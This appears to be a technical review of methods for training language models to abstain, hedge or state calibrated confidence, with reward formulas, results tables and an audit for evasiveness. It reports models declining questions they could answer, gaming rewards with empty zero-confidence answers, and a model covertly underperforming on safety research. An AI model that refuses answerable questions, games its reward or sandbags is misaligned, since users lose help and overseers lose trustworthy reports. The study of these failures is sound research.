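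The collapse depends on Che and colleagues having chosen training questions so that answering everything would lose points. This explanation fits the results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues less well, since their TruthRL models settled at answer rates between 19% and 92%, depending on the model and the questions, rather than declining every question. Rewards cancelling out within groups seems to explain those plateaus better, though nobody has tested this directly.

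Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that trained models are also hard to steer by changing the prompt, and Goren and colleagues had already found that telling models how confident to be made little difference.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

During training, *UCPO* (2026) compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so abstentions don't distort the comparison. It sets the advantage of an abstention separately, as a multiple of the advantage of a right answer. This multiple changes during training so that abstaining remains worthwhile while the model makes many errors.

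In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep TruthRL's rewards but adjust for how hard each question is. If a share p̂ of the attempts in a group are right, they add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. Abstaining therefore gets a bonus of 0.5 when one attempt in four is right, and a penalty of 0.5 when three in four are. They add this term after GRPO calculates the advantages. When they built it into the reward instead, it raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

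The gains are small. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and each result comes from a single training run. When reduced to 0.3 times its strength, the adjustment did worse than no adjustment on most of the six representative sets.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that such methods can't fully prevent collapse, given the vanishing signals that Che and colleagues describe. Che and colleagues don't go that far. They prove that discarding uninformative groups and sampling new ones doesn't help, but they say that changing the score or the calculation of advantages can. Still, TIAR makes no adjustment when every reply in a group is an abstention, so once the model has stopped attempting a question, TIAR does nothing to make it try again. Che and colleagues prefer to make the model answer every question during training, with a confidence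 attached, and to apply a cut-off only when the model is in use.

### Answering better or declining better

A trained model may make fewer errors because it has become better at choosing which questions to decline, because it declines more often, or because it can answer more questions correctly. Even declining at random lowers the number of wrong answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. They count the questions the trained model answers, then have the original model answer every question and keep the same number of its answers, choosing those with the highest confidence.

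At a given coverage c, they split the risk into exact parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, of which it would have gotten 24 wrong, so D is 0.8. Of the 70 it still answers, five change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so A is 3/70. That leaves 40 − 24 − 3 = 13 wrong answers out of 70, a risk of 18.6%, which matches the formula.

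They applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. When they instead filtered the original model's answers by a confidence score, the share of withheld answers that were wrong was 59.5% with average token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. Training the model to abstain had therefore not made it better at choosing what to decline than filtering the original model's answers with a good confidence score. TruthRL still had a lower risk because it answered better, with A averaging 5.1 percentage points.

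This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and using a separate confidence score to decide when to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a probe on the model's activations. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set, at the coverage of each abstention method.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
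|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the untrained model's answers. The accuracy-trained model had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons over three abstention rewards, and its mean risk was 1.5 points lower. That lead comes entirely from Qwen3 8B, the one reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. The two approaches are therefore about equally accurate, but with the probe a developer can change the threshold at any time, using a low one for trivia and a high one for elevator load limits.

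Adding a probe to a TruthRL model gives only part of this flexibility, because the probe can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model has already declined to give. At low coverage, this combination sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model.

Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama. The probe held up because the researchers refitted it to the trained model, so it needs a fresh set of marked answers after each round of training.

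All three models are open, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered from memory. Larger models may be better at distinguishing questions they can answer from those they can't, which could make abstention training more effective. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgments on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong, so the true risks are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

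The questions also had answers of a few words, each making one claim, so a model trained on them learns only to decline whole questions. A developer could apply a probe to each claim in a longer answer, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the developer would need examples with individual claims marked as well as whole answers.

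## Training models to state their confidence in each claim

Che and colleagues prefer an alternative in which the model answers every question and states its confidence in each answer. Training a model to do this requires a reward that it maximizes by stating its actual chance of being right.

### A reward for honest confidence

The simplest reward subtracts the distance between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This fails because it would teach the model to exaggerate. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, a model that honestly states 0.7 loses 0.3 points when right and 0.7 when wrong, or 0.42 on average. A model that states 1 loses only 0.3 on average.

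The Brier score squares the distance. If p is the true chance of being right, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model's expected loss is lowest when it states the true probability. The table shows this for p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
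|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. It would still make a bad reward on its own, because the model also chooses its answers. The model could answer that Lima is the capital of France, state a confidence of 0, and receive no penalty.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². That average is 0.49 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right and 0.09 for one that is 30% likely, so the model does best by giving the answer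 most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. When the researchers removed the point for being right, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score's penalty for a confident error has no limit, and a model that accurately states its probability p of being right gets an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. An honest attempt does better only if it is more than about 65% likely to succeed. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model had to predict which of five options would come up next. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid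 answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34% right. On real questions, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Rewarding only right answers gave an accuracy of 63.0% on test questions and a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward gave a similar accuracy, 62.1%, but lowered the calibration error to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

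The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. With the newer Qwen3 8B, the error on the original type of question fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

A developer can get part of the benefit without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for being right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the two-paragraph questions. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the combined reward, or 0.78 when the combined reward was used with an extra warm-up stage. But the separate model did worse on unfamiliar types of question, and using it requires running a second large model.

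### From whole answers to single claims

It isn't clear what a single confidence for a long answer should mean. The ten confidences in the biography of Elsa Varnholt average 0.66. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is right is the product of the ten, which is only 0.6%. A reader can use the average to judge roughly how much of the text to believe, and the low product is a reason not to rely on all of it. But a reader can't tell from either number that the claim about eleven moss species is the weakest.

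Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to obtain confidences for single steps from a reward for the final answer. They start from users who tolerate different amounts of risk. A user with cut-off t wants an answer only if it is more than t likely to be right, where t is L/(1+L) for an error penalty of L. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and silence 2t − 1, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p is above t. If the model states q and software withholds the answer whenever q is below t, the average reward over all values of t from 0 to 1 is

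1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

Damani and colleagues use this same reward. A model that maximizes it therefore suits users with any error penalty, so nobody has to choose L before training. Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method of stating t in the prompt and penalizing errors accordingly. The refusal rate hardly changed with t, and the model declined to answer too often even when t was 0.

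They then trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with the averaged reward. On 100 very hard problems, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5. Its accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training.

To train the model's confidence in single steps, the researchers had it give a confidence for each step of its solution, then combined these into one number to compare with the final result. Multiplying the confidences can leave each one too high. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 0.8 each, the product is 0.11, which is suitably low, so training does little to reduce the individual confidences. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for single steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplying, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

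The method assumes that the final answer is right only if every step is right. A biography has no final answer, so training on biographies requires judging whether each claim is correct. *LoVeC* (2025) had already applied reinforcement learning to stated confidence in long factual texts, and found that the improvement carried over to new data and to short answers.

### CURE, stage by stage

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) present CURE, a training method they applied mainly to Llama 3.1 8B. The model first reasons about the question and notes its doubts, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. In one worked example they wrote for the model, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4, and the claim that they killed several gets 0.95. This resembles Selective Abstraction, except that the model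 writes the vaguer claim as it reasons.

The training starts with about 3,000 examples of this format. A checker called VeriScore searches for evidence on each claim, and a larger model then corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to make claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning. Without this step, the model produced claims such as "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which nobody can check without knowing which series it refers to.

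In the confidence training that follows, the model writes four outputs for each of 4,000 prompts, and the researchers take the one with the worst Brier score. The larger model rewrites the confidences in that output and the reasons for them but leaves the claims unchanged. The researchers then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour the corrected output over the original. Since both contain the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence.

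The last stage trains for accuracy, with a reward of

(z₁ − 0.6) + (z₂ − 0.6) + … + (zₙ − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The reward changes only the words of the claims. The researchers exclude the confidences and the reasons for them from the update, so that this stage doesn't undo the previous one.

The 0.6 is a fixed deduction for each claim. Without it, a claim with a 10% chance of being true would still add 0.1 points on average, so the model could raise its score by adding guesses. With it, a true claim adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true, the same cut-off as for an error penalty of 1.5. The deduction doesn't discourage padding with easy truths, since ten extra claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, would add 3.8 points on average. Only the separate relevance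 check guards against such padding. With a deduction of 1, a true claim would add nothing, and Liu and Wang found that the model became too conservative.

When someone uses the model, a separate threshold removes claims with confidence below 0.8 before the model writes the final text. Users can change this threshold without retraining the model.

The table shows the results for biographies. Liu and Wang call factual precision "accuracy" and measure it with VeriScore.

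| After this stage | Factual precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Examples of the format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Relevant, checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Confidence training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Precision rose by 20 points, but calibration was worse than in the original model. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was often wrong and its confidence was uniformly low, so its confidence happened to match its accuracy. They consider AUROC the better measure, but it also fell slightly for biographies. The comparison is imperfect because the original model's confidences came from token probabilities, while CURE's were stated.

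Results were better on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, where the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, and on LongFact, where it rose from 0.591 to 0.669. With Qwen3 4B, it also rose on biographies, from 0.513 to 0.672, although only 24.6% of the claims in those biographies had support.

Most of the gain in precision came from the confidence training, which uses pairs with identical claims. This is probably because the 0.8 threshold removes more false claims once the model gives them lower confidence. The model seems to have learned mainly which claims to leave out, since training for accuracy added just 1.2 points.

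### Why joint training drifts towards high confidence

In theory, a single reward should train a model both to make true claims and to state honest confidences, and this worked for Damani and colleagues. But when Liu and Wang added a Brier term for each claim to the accuracy reward, about 95% of the model's confidences exceeded 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

For example, suppose an output has 20 claims, 16 of them true, all with a confidence of 1. Lowering every confidence to 0.8 would make the model perfectly calibrated and reduce the total Brier loss from 4 to 3.2, a gain of 0.8 points. Replacing one false claim with a true one gains 2 points, one for the true claim and one from the Brier term. GRPO compares whole outputs that contain different claims, so luck with a single claim can hide the benefit of better confidences. The penalty for stating 1 for everything also shrinks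 as the model becomes more accurate.

Another weakness of the joint reward, as Liu and Wang write it, is that it also gives each claim a constant 1 point. If the penalty per claim was still 0.6, an honestly rated claim received p² + 0.4 on average, so adding even a claim certain to be false increased the total reward. Part of the failure may therefore come from this particular reward.

Separating the two goals wasn't enough by itself to improve on joint training. On FactBench, the best joint version had an AUROC of 0.621. Training only the confidences gave 0.602 with GRPO and 0.648 with DPO, and the final stage raised the DPO result to 0.667. The joint version's precision was close to the full method's (83.9% against 84.4%), so the separate stages mainly improved how well the confidences ranked the claims.

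*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also identifies a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration, and recommends separating them. Yet for short answers, Damani and colleagues found that joint training gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 when they trained only the confidences of a model already trained for accuracy. A bad confidence visibly affects the reward for a short answer, which has only one claim, but it is one small term among many in an output with 20 claims. Among more recent methods, *RL-ARC* (2026) trains for both at once and also uses confidences that the model states during its reasoning, while ReDoubt, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), trains for accuracy first and confidence afterwards.

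### Exploring freely and committing selectively

A model can label parts of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, instead of giving numbers, and write its answer from the reliable parts. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this Calibration-Aware Generation in *Only Say What You Know*. They let a model reason and answer as usual, then checked each step of the reasoning with VeriScore, counting a step as reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer using only the reliable steps, without adding anything new. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 68% to 80%. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers so that it would produce both by itself.

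The table gives averages over five sets of questions, before and after this training. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of each answer's precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined score | Combined score, trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 → 64.1 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 60.6 → 63.2 | 37.9 |
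| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 73.1 | 65.6 → 69.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 → 65.3 | 63.2 → 69.2 | 55.8 → 64.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 | 24.2 |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points in every model. Further training, in which the smaller models learned from the largest one in their family, restored part of the recall the Qwen models had lost. The Llama models' rise in recall probably has little to do with caution, because reinforcement learning for factuality alone raised their recall even more.

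Models trained to decline whole questions did far worse than the original models. This is partly because the scoring gives zero to an answer with no supported claims, so declining can never score higher than a bad answer. If the scoring penalized errors, the gap would be smaller.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the labels affect the answer. The model wrote longer answers when they changed some "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter ones when they did the reverse. The labels therefore influence the answer whether or not they are right. A lenient cut-off for calling a step reliable, around 40% to 50% of its claims, worked best because a stricter one removed too much useful content.

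### Knowing its limits or avoiding certain kinds of claim

A model could do well on these measures even if its confidence doesn't reflect which facts it has learned. Suppose half of its claims are about professions, 90% of them true, and half are about dates, 50% of them true. If it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every claim about a profession and 0.5 to every claim about a date, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74, higher than CURE achieved on any of the three sets of questions. But these scores don't distinguish the dates it has learned from the ones it has guessed. Cutting its low-confidence claims would remove all the dates, including the correct half.

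Some of the training probably teaches such habits. Luo and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to pay particular attention to dates, names, numbers and locations when rewriting, so a model that imitates the rewrites may learn to avoid such details in general. They also ran a version without reliability labels in the reasoning, which still achieved about 40% of the full improvement in the combined score for Qwen3 14B and about 60% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the benefit therefore came without the model explicitly judging the reliability of its steps.

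If VeriScore finds no evidence for an obscure but true claim, the training lowers the model's confidence in it. The model's stated confidence then reflects both what it knows and what a web search can confirm.

The best evidence that models learn something more general comes from tests on unfamiliar material. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The training included no such questions, so the improvement can't have come from learning which kinds of fact to avoid. The model may have learned to detect hesitation in its own reasoning.

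The confidences themselves transferred less well. The model got only 5.8% of the factual questions right, and its calibration error was 0.46, so it remained badly overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was similar, at 0.45, but Grok 4's was lower, at 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe their model's calibration as on par with both.

A more direct test would calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of claim. If a model assigns higher confidence to true birth dates than to false ones, for people who are about equally well known, its confidence partly reflects the limits of what it has learned. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that it has learned only that birth dates in general are error-prone.

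### How much true content is lost

Recall scores can understate what a cautious model leaves out. If recall is capped at an expected 20 claims for a question, an answer that goes from 40 supported claims to 20 still scores 100%. After the training by Luo and colleagues, the Qwen models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter, but their average recall fell by only a few points. If the number of claims had shrunk in proportion to length, Qwen3 8B would have lost more than half of its true claims. The shorter answers may instead have had less repetition and filler, but we can't tell from the capped score.

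Liu and Wang measured recall against lists of reference facts, which avoids the cap, and described CURE's recall as competitive with the original model's. But they used a different set of questions, so it is unclear how many true claims the biographies lost while their precision rose by 20 points. Counting the supported claims in each biography before and after training would show how many were lost.

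A model that can search may not need to lose them. When Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B retrieved documents, its combined score for biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4 without special training. Their training alone raised it to 49.7, and the two together raised it to 86.5. The checker also relies on web searches, which favours answers based on retrieved text, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

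## Telling justified caution from evasiveness

Training a model to decline, hedge or delete doubtful claims usually reduces the number of false claims it makes. That reduction alone doesn't prove the training worked, because a model can also make fewer errors by withholding things it knows. A model is evasive if it declines, hedges or stays vague when a direct answer would have served the user better, given the stakes. To detect evasiveness, a tester has to find out what the model would have said and decide how much harm an error would do, but most scores account for neither.

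### Scores that reward guessing or silence

Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, gives no credit for declining to answer, so it rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

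The error rate over all questions has the opposite fault. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. The table compares four ways it could behave. In the third row, it declines 320 questions, 280 of which it would have got wrong.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
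|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| Declines half at random | 30% | 20% | 40% | 29% | 10% |
| Declines 320, mostly would-be errors | 56% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 44% |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | none given | 0% | 0% |

A model that declines half of all questions at random halves its error rate over all questions, even though it hasn't shown that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Declining at random doesn't lower the error rate among the answers given, but a model could bring that rate to zero by answering only the easiest question.

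The fifth column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Declining questions at random lowers it almost as much as choosing well which ones to decline. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, because the denominator counts only wrong answers and declined questions.

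Scoring by right answers minus wrong answers ranks the third row first, which is correct when the error penalty L is 1. At L = 9, the same behaviour would score −52 per 100 questions, which is worse than declining every question. So no single score can identify evasiveness at every level of stakes.

### The same silence at two stakes

Suppose a model declines 300 questions, and when a tester then asks for its best guess on each, 240 of the guesses are right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns 0, answering all 300 would have earned 240 − 60L points. At L = 1 that is 180 points, which the model gave up by declining. At L = 9 it is −300 points, a loss the model avoided. Declining these questions is therefore evasive in a trivia game, where L = 1, but justified where an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering and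 declining score the same at L = 4.

The total can hide justified caution on some questions and evasiveness on others. Suppose the model guesses correctly on 190 of 200 easier questions and 50 of 100 harder ones. At L = 9, answering the easier questions would have earned 100 points and answering the harder ones would have lost 400. Answering none of the questions was better than answering all of them, but the model was still evasive about the 200 easier ones. A tester should therefore sort the guesses by difficulty or by the model's confidence before judging them.

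Chance also makes the verdict less certain. If the model gets 240 of 300 guesses right, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 85%, which puts the break-even penalty between roughly 3 and 6.

Figures from Kalai and colleagues allow the same calculation for GPT-5-mini, the model that declined often and so had slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini. On ordinary factual questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. When it was told that only right answers earned credit and asked for its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined just 1.5%. The share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and the share of wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. Declining was therefore justified for any L above about 0.1, which covers nearly every real use.

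Claude Opus 4.5 had been holding back more. It got 37% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declined about a third. When asked to guess, it got 46% right. Assuming it then answered every question, about 27% of its extra guesses were right, so declining was worthwhile only if L was above roughly 0.4, which is still a low threshold.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The instruction that made GPT-5-mini guess is what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, a question that comes with its scoring rule. In their experiment with four leading models, the stated credit for declining to answer corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

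The aim was to find out whether an openly stated rubric would make the consistency check, in which a model answers twice, look worth adopting. Without a stated rubric, the check had lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who compared accuracy alone would have rejected it.

The table gives scores per 100 questions, with the check's effect shown after the comma.

| Model | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 0, stated |
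|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43, 52 | 46, 55 | 71, 73 |
| GPT-5 | 5, 28 | 18, 30 | 50, 51 |
| Grok 4 | 2, 21 | 22, 26 | 49, 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7, 14 | 14, 17 | 46, 47 |

Simply stating the penalty raised the scores by 3 to 20 points at L = 1, so the models could adjust their caution when they knew the rule. The check added another 3 to 12 points and also improved every model's score at penalties of 3 and 9.

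Declining is pointless at L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains in the last column come from having a second attempt and are not evidence about caution.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so on hard questions with high stakes they answered too often rather than being evasive.

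With an open rubric, the model also doesn't have to judge the stakes itself, so a model that follows the stated penalties perfectly may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. The scoring has only three outcomes, and none of them fits a hedged reply such as "probably Leipzig".

### Stating rewards in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more selective about when they answer by changing only the prompt. The prompt asks the model for a numerical confidence, states the points for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right.

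Whenever a model declined, the researchers asked again and made it guess. This let them calculate two shares: how many of the would-be errors the model had declined, and how many of the would-be right answers it had given. They combine these as

J = share of errors declined + share of right answers given − 1

A model that declines 30% of questions at random catches 30% of its errors and keeps 70% of its right answers, so its J is 0. J is 1 when a model declines every question it would get wrong and no others. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, the model that declined 320 has a J of 0.63.

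The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

| Method | Answered | Wrong, of answers given | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| I-CALM without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| I-CALM without the confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
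| I-CALM without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence, same coverage as I-CALM | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |

The simple instruction to admit uncertainty gave the lowest error rate, but it also led to the most evasion of any complete method. With that instruction, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of the questions, and GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% under I-CALM. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to prevent much of this over-caution, since GPT-5 mini answered fewer than half as many questions when I-CALM left out that request.

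Zong and colleagues report that, at equal coverage, I-CALM improved J by an average of 28.7% over a plain cut-off on the model's stated confidence. Most of that gain came from the much older Llama model, which improved by 78%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 16% and GPT-5 mini got 8% worse, so the case for I-CALM on recent models is modest.

The models also don't seem to use the announced points to work out when to answer. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should make a model answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini declined 48% of the questions it would have got wrong at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect. The model should then have declined every question, because no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

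Even in the main version, GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by declining every question. It chose fairly well which questions to decline, but it answered too many given how they were scored.

### An audit for evasiveness

These experiments suggest five tests for a model that someone has trained to be careful. Each can mislead when used alone.

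The tester can vary the stakes by asking the same questions under several penalties for wrong answers. The model should answer nearly everything when there is no penalty and decline more as the penalty rises. The tester should also check which answers it drops. When the penalty L rises from 1 to 9, the confidence needed to answer rises from 50% to 90%, so the model should drop answers whose confidence falls in that range. If 97% of the dropped answers turn out to be right, the model is overreacting.

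A model may pass by following the instruction and still be evasive when nobody states a penalty. It may also react to the wording more than the numbers, as GPT-5 mini did. Describing a situation instead of stating a penalty avoids some of these problems. For example, the model could get the same question about an elevator's load limit from someone writing a quiz and from someone about to move a piano.

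**Asking for a best guess on declined questions** is the most direct test, because it shows what answer the model held back. It would have revealed the problem with the small model that Che and colleagues trained, which almost stopped answering questions it could get right at least 94% of the time.

Some correct guesses don't show knowledge, since about a quarter of blind guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right. Asking again also gives the model another attempt, and it may think harder than it did the first time. The most serious weakness is that the model may not really try, so poor guesses don't prove that it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. Comparing the guesses with the answers the model gave before it was trained to be cautious can reveal a suspicious drop in accuracy.

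As with abstention training, the tester compares the two models at equal coverage, which means comparing the trained model's answers with an equal number of the original model's most confident ones. The trained model should make fewer errors. A model that withholds answers at random fails this test because it drops right and wrong answers alike.

Comparing the original and trained models at equal coverage does not test whether that coverage is sensible. A model that answers only 50 of 1,000 questions could choose those 50 perfectly and still be useless, which the best-guess test would show. The comparison also depends on the confidence score used for the original model, because a weak score makes the trained model look better.

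**If a model's caution is justified, its hedged claims should be false more often than its plain ones.** Suppose a model makes 200 claims, 40 of them false, and hedges 50. If 25 of the hedged claims are false, half of that group is wrong, compared with 10% of the plain claims, so the hedges help readers see which claims to doubt. If the model hedged at random, about 20% of each group would be false, and the hedges would protect the model from blame without helping readers.

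The gap between the two groups doesn't show whether the model hedges too often. A claim that is 97% likely to be true usually needs no hedge, so the tester should look for groups of hedged claims that are nearly always right. A model can also create a large gap by hedging every claim about dates and none about professions, so the comparison should cover claims of the same kind. The tester should also decide what counts as a hedge. "Reportedly" might be one, but a closing line such as "I may have made mistakes" applies to every claim, so it doesn't help the reader tell which ones are less certain.

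**Measure the information lost to vagueness.** A vague answer can pass all the tests so far because it is neither a refusal nor an error. The tester can ask for a precise version of each vague claim and check how often it is right. Suppose the vague version is certainly true and keeps a share v of the precise version's value. Being precise is then worthwhile if

p − L(1 − p) > v, or equivalently p > (v + L)/(1 + L)

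Suppose "in the 1870s" is worth 70% as much to a reader as the exact birth year. A model should then give an exact year only if its chance of being right is at least 85% when L = 1, or 97% when L = 9. If a model wrote "in the 1870s" for 100 people but could have named the right year for 90 of them, it was too vague for a casual reader (L = 1) but not for someone preparing a legal document (L = 9).

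Choosing v is difficult. Software can compute the measure of information that Goren and colleagues use, but that measure reflects rarity more than usefulness. Asking readers which version they need is slower, and they may disagree. A precise guess, like any other best guess, also might not reflect the information the model has.

For a long answer, the tester has to apply all this to each claim separately, by comparing the cautious answer with the original, listing what the model deleted, hedged or generalised, and checking each original claim. Neither the experiments with open rubrics nor those with I-CALM did this, and both used questions with one short answer.

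### Where current models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the broadest regular comparison of current models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model's main score is its right answers minus its wrong ones per 100 questions, with no penalty for declining. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

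By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores come from version 1.1, which is harder because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Comparing them with earlier scores therefore understates the year's progress.

The ranking assumes a penalty of L = 1. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. The table shows how those answers would score at other penalties.

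| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

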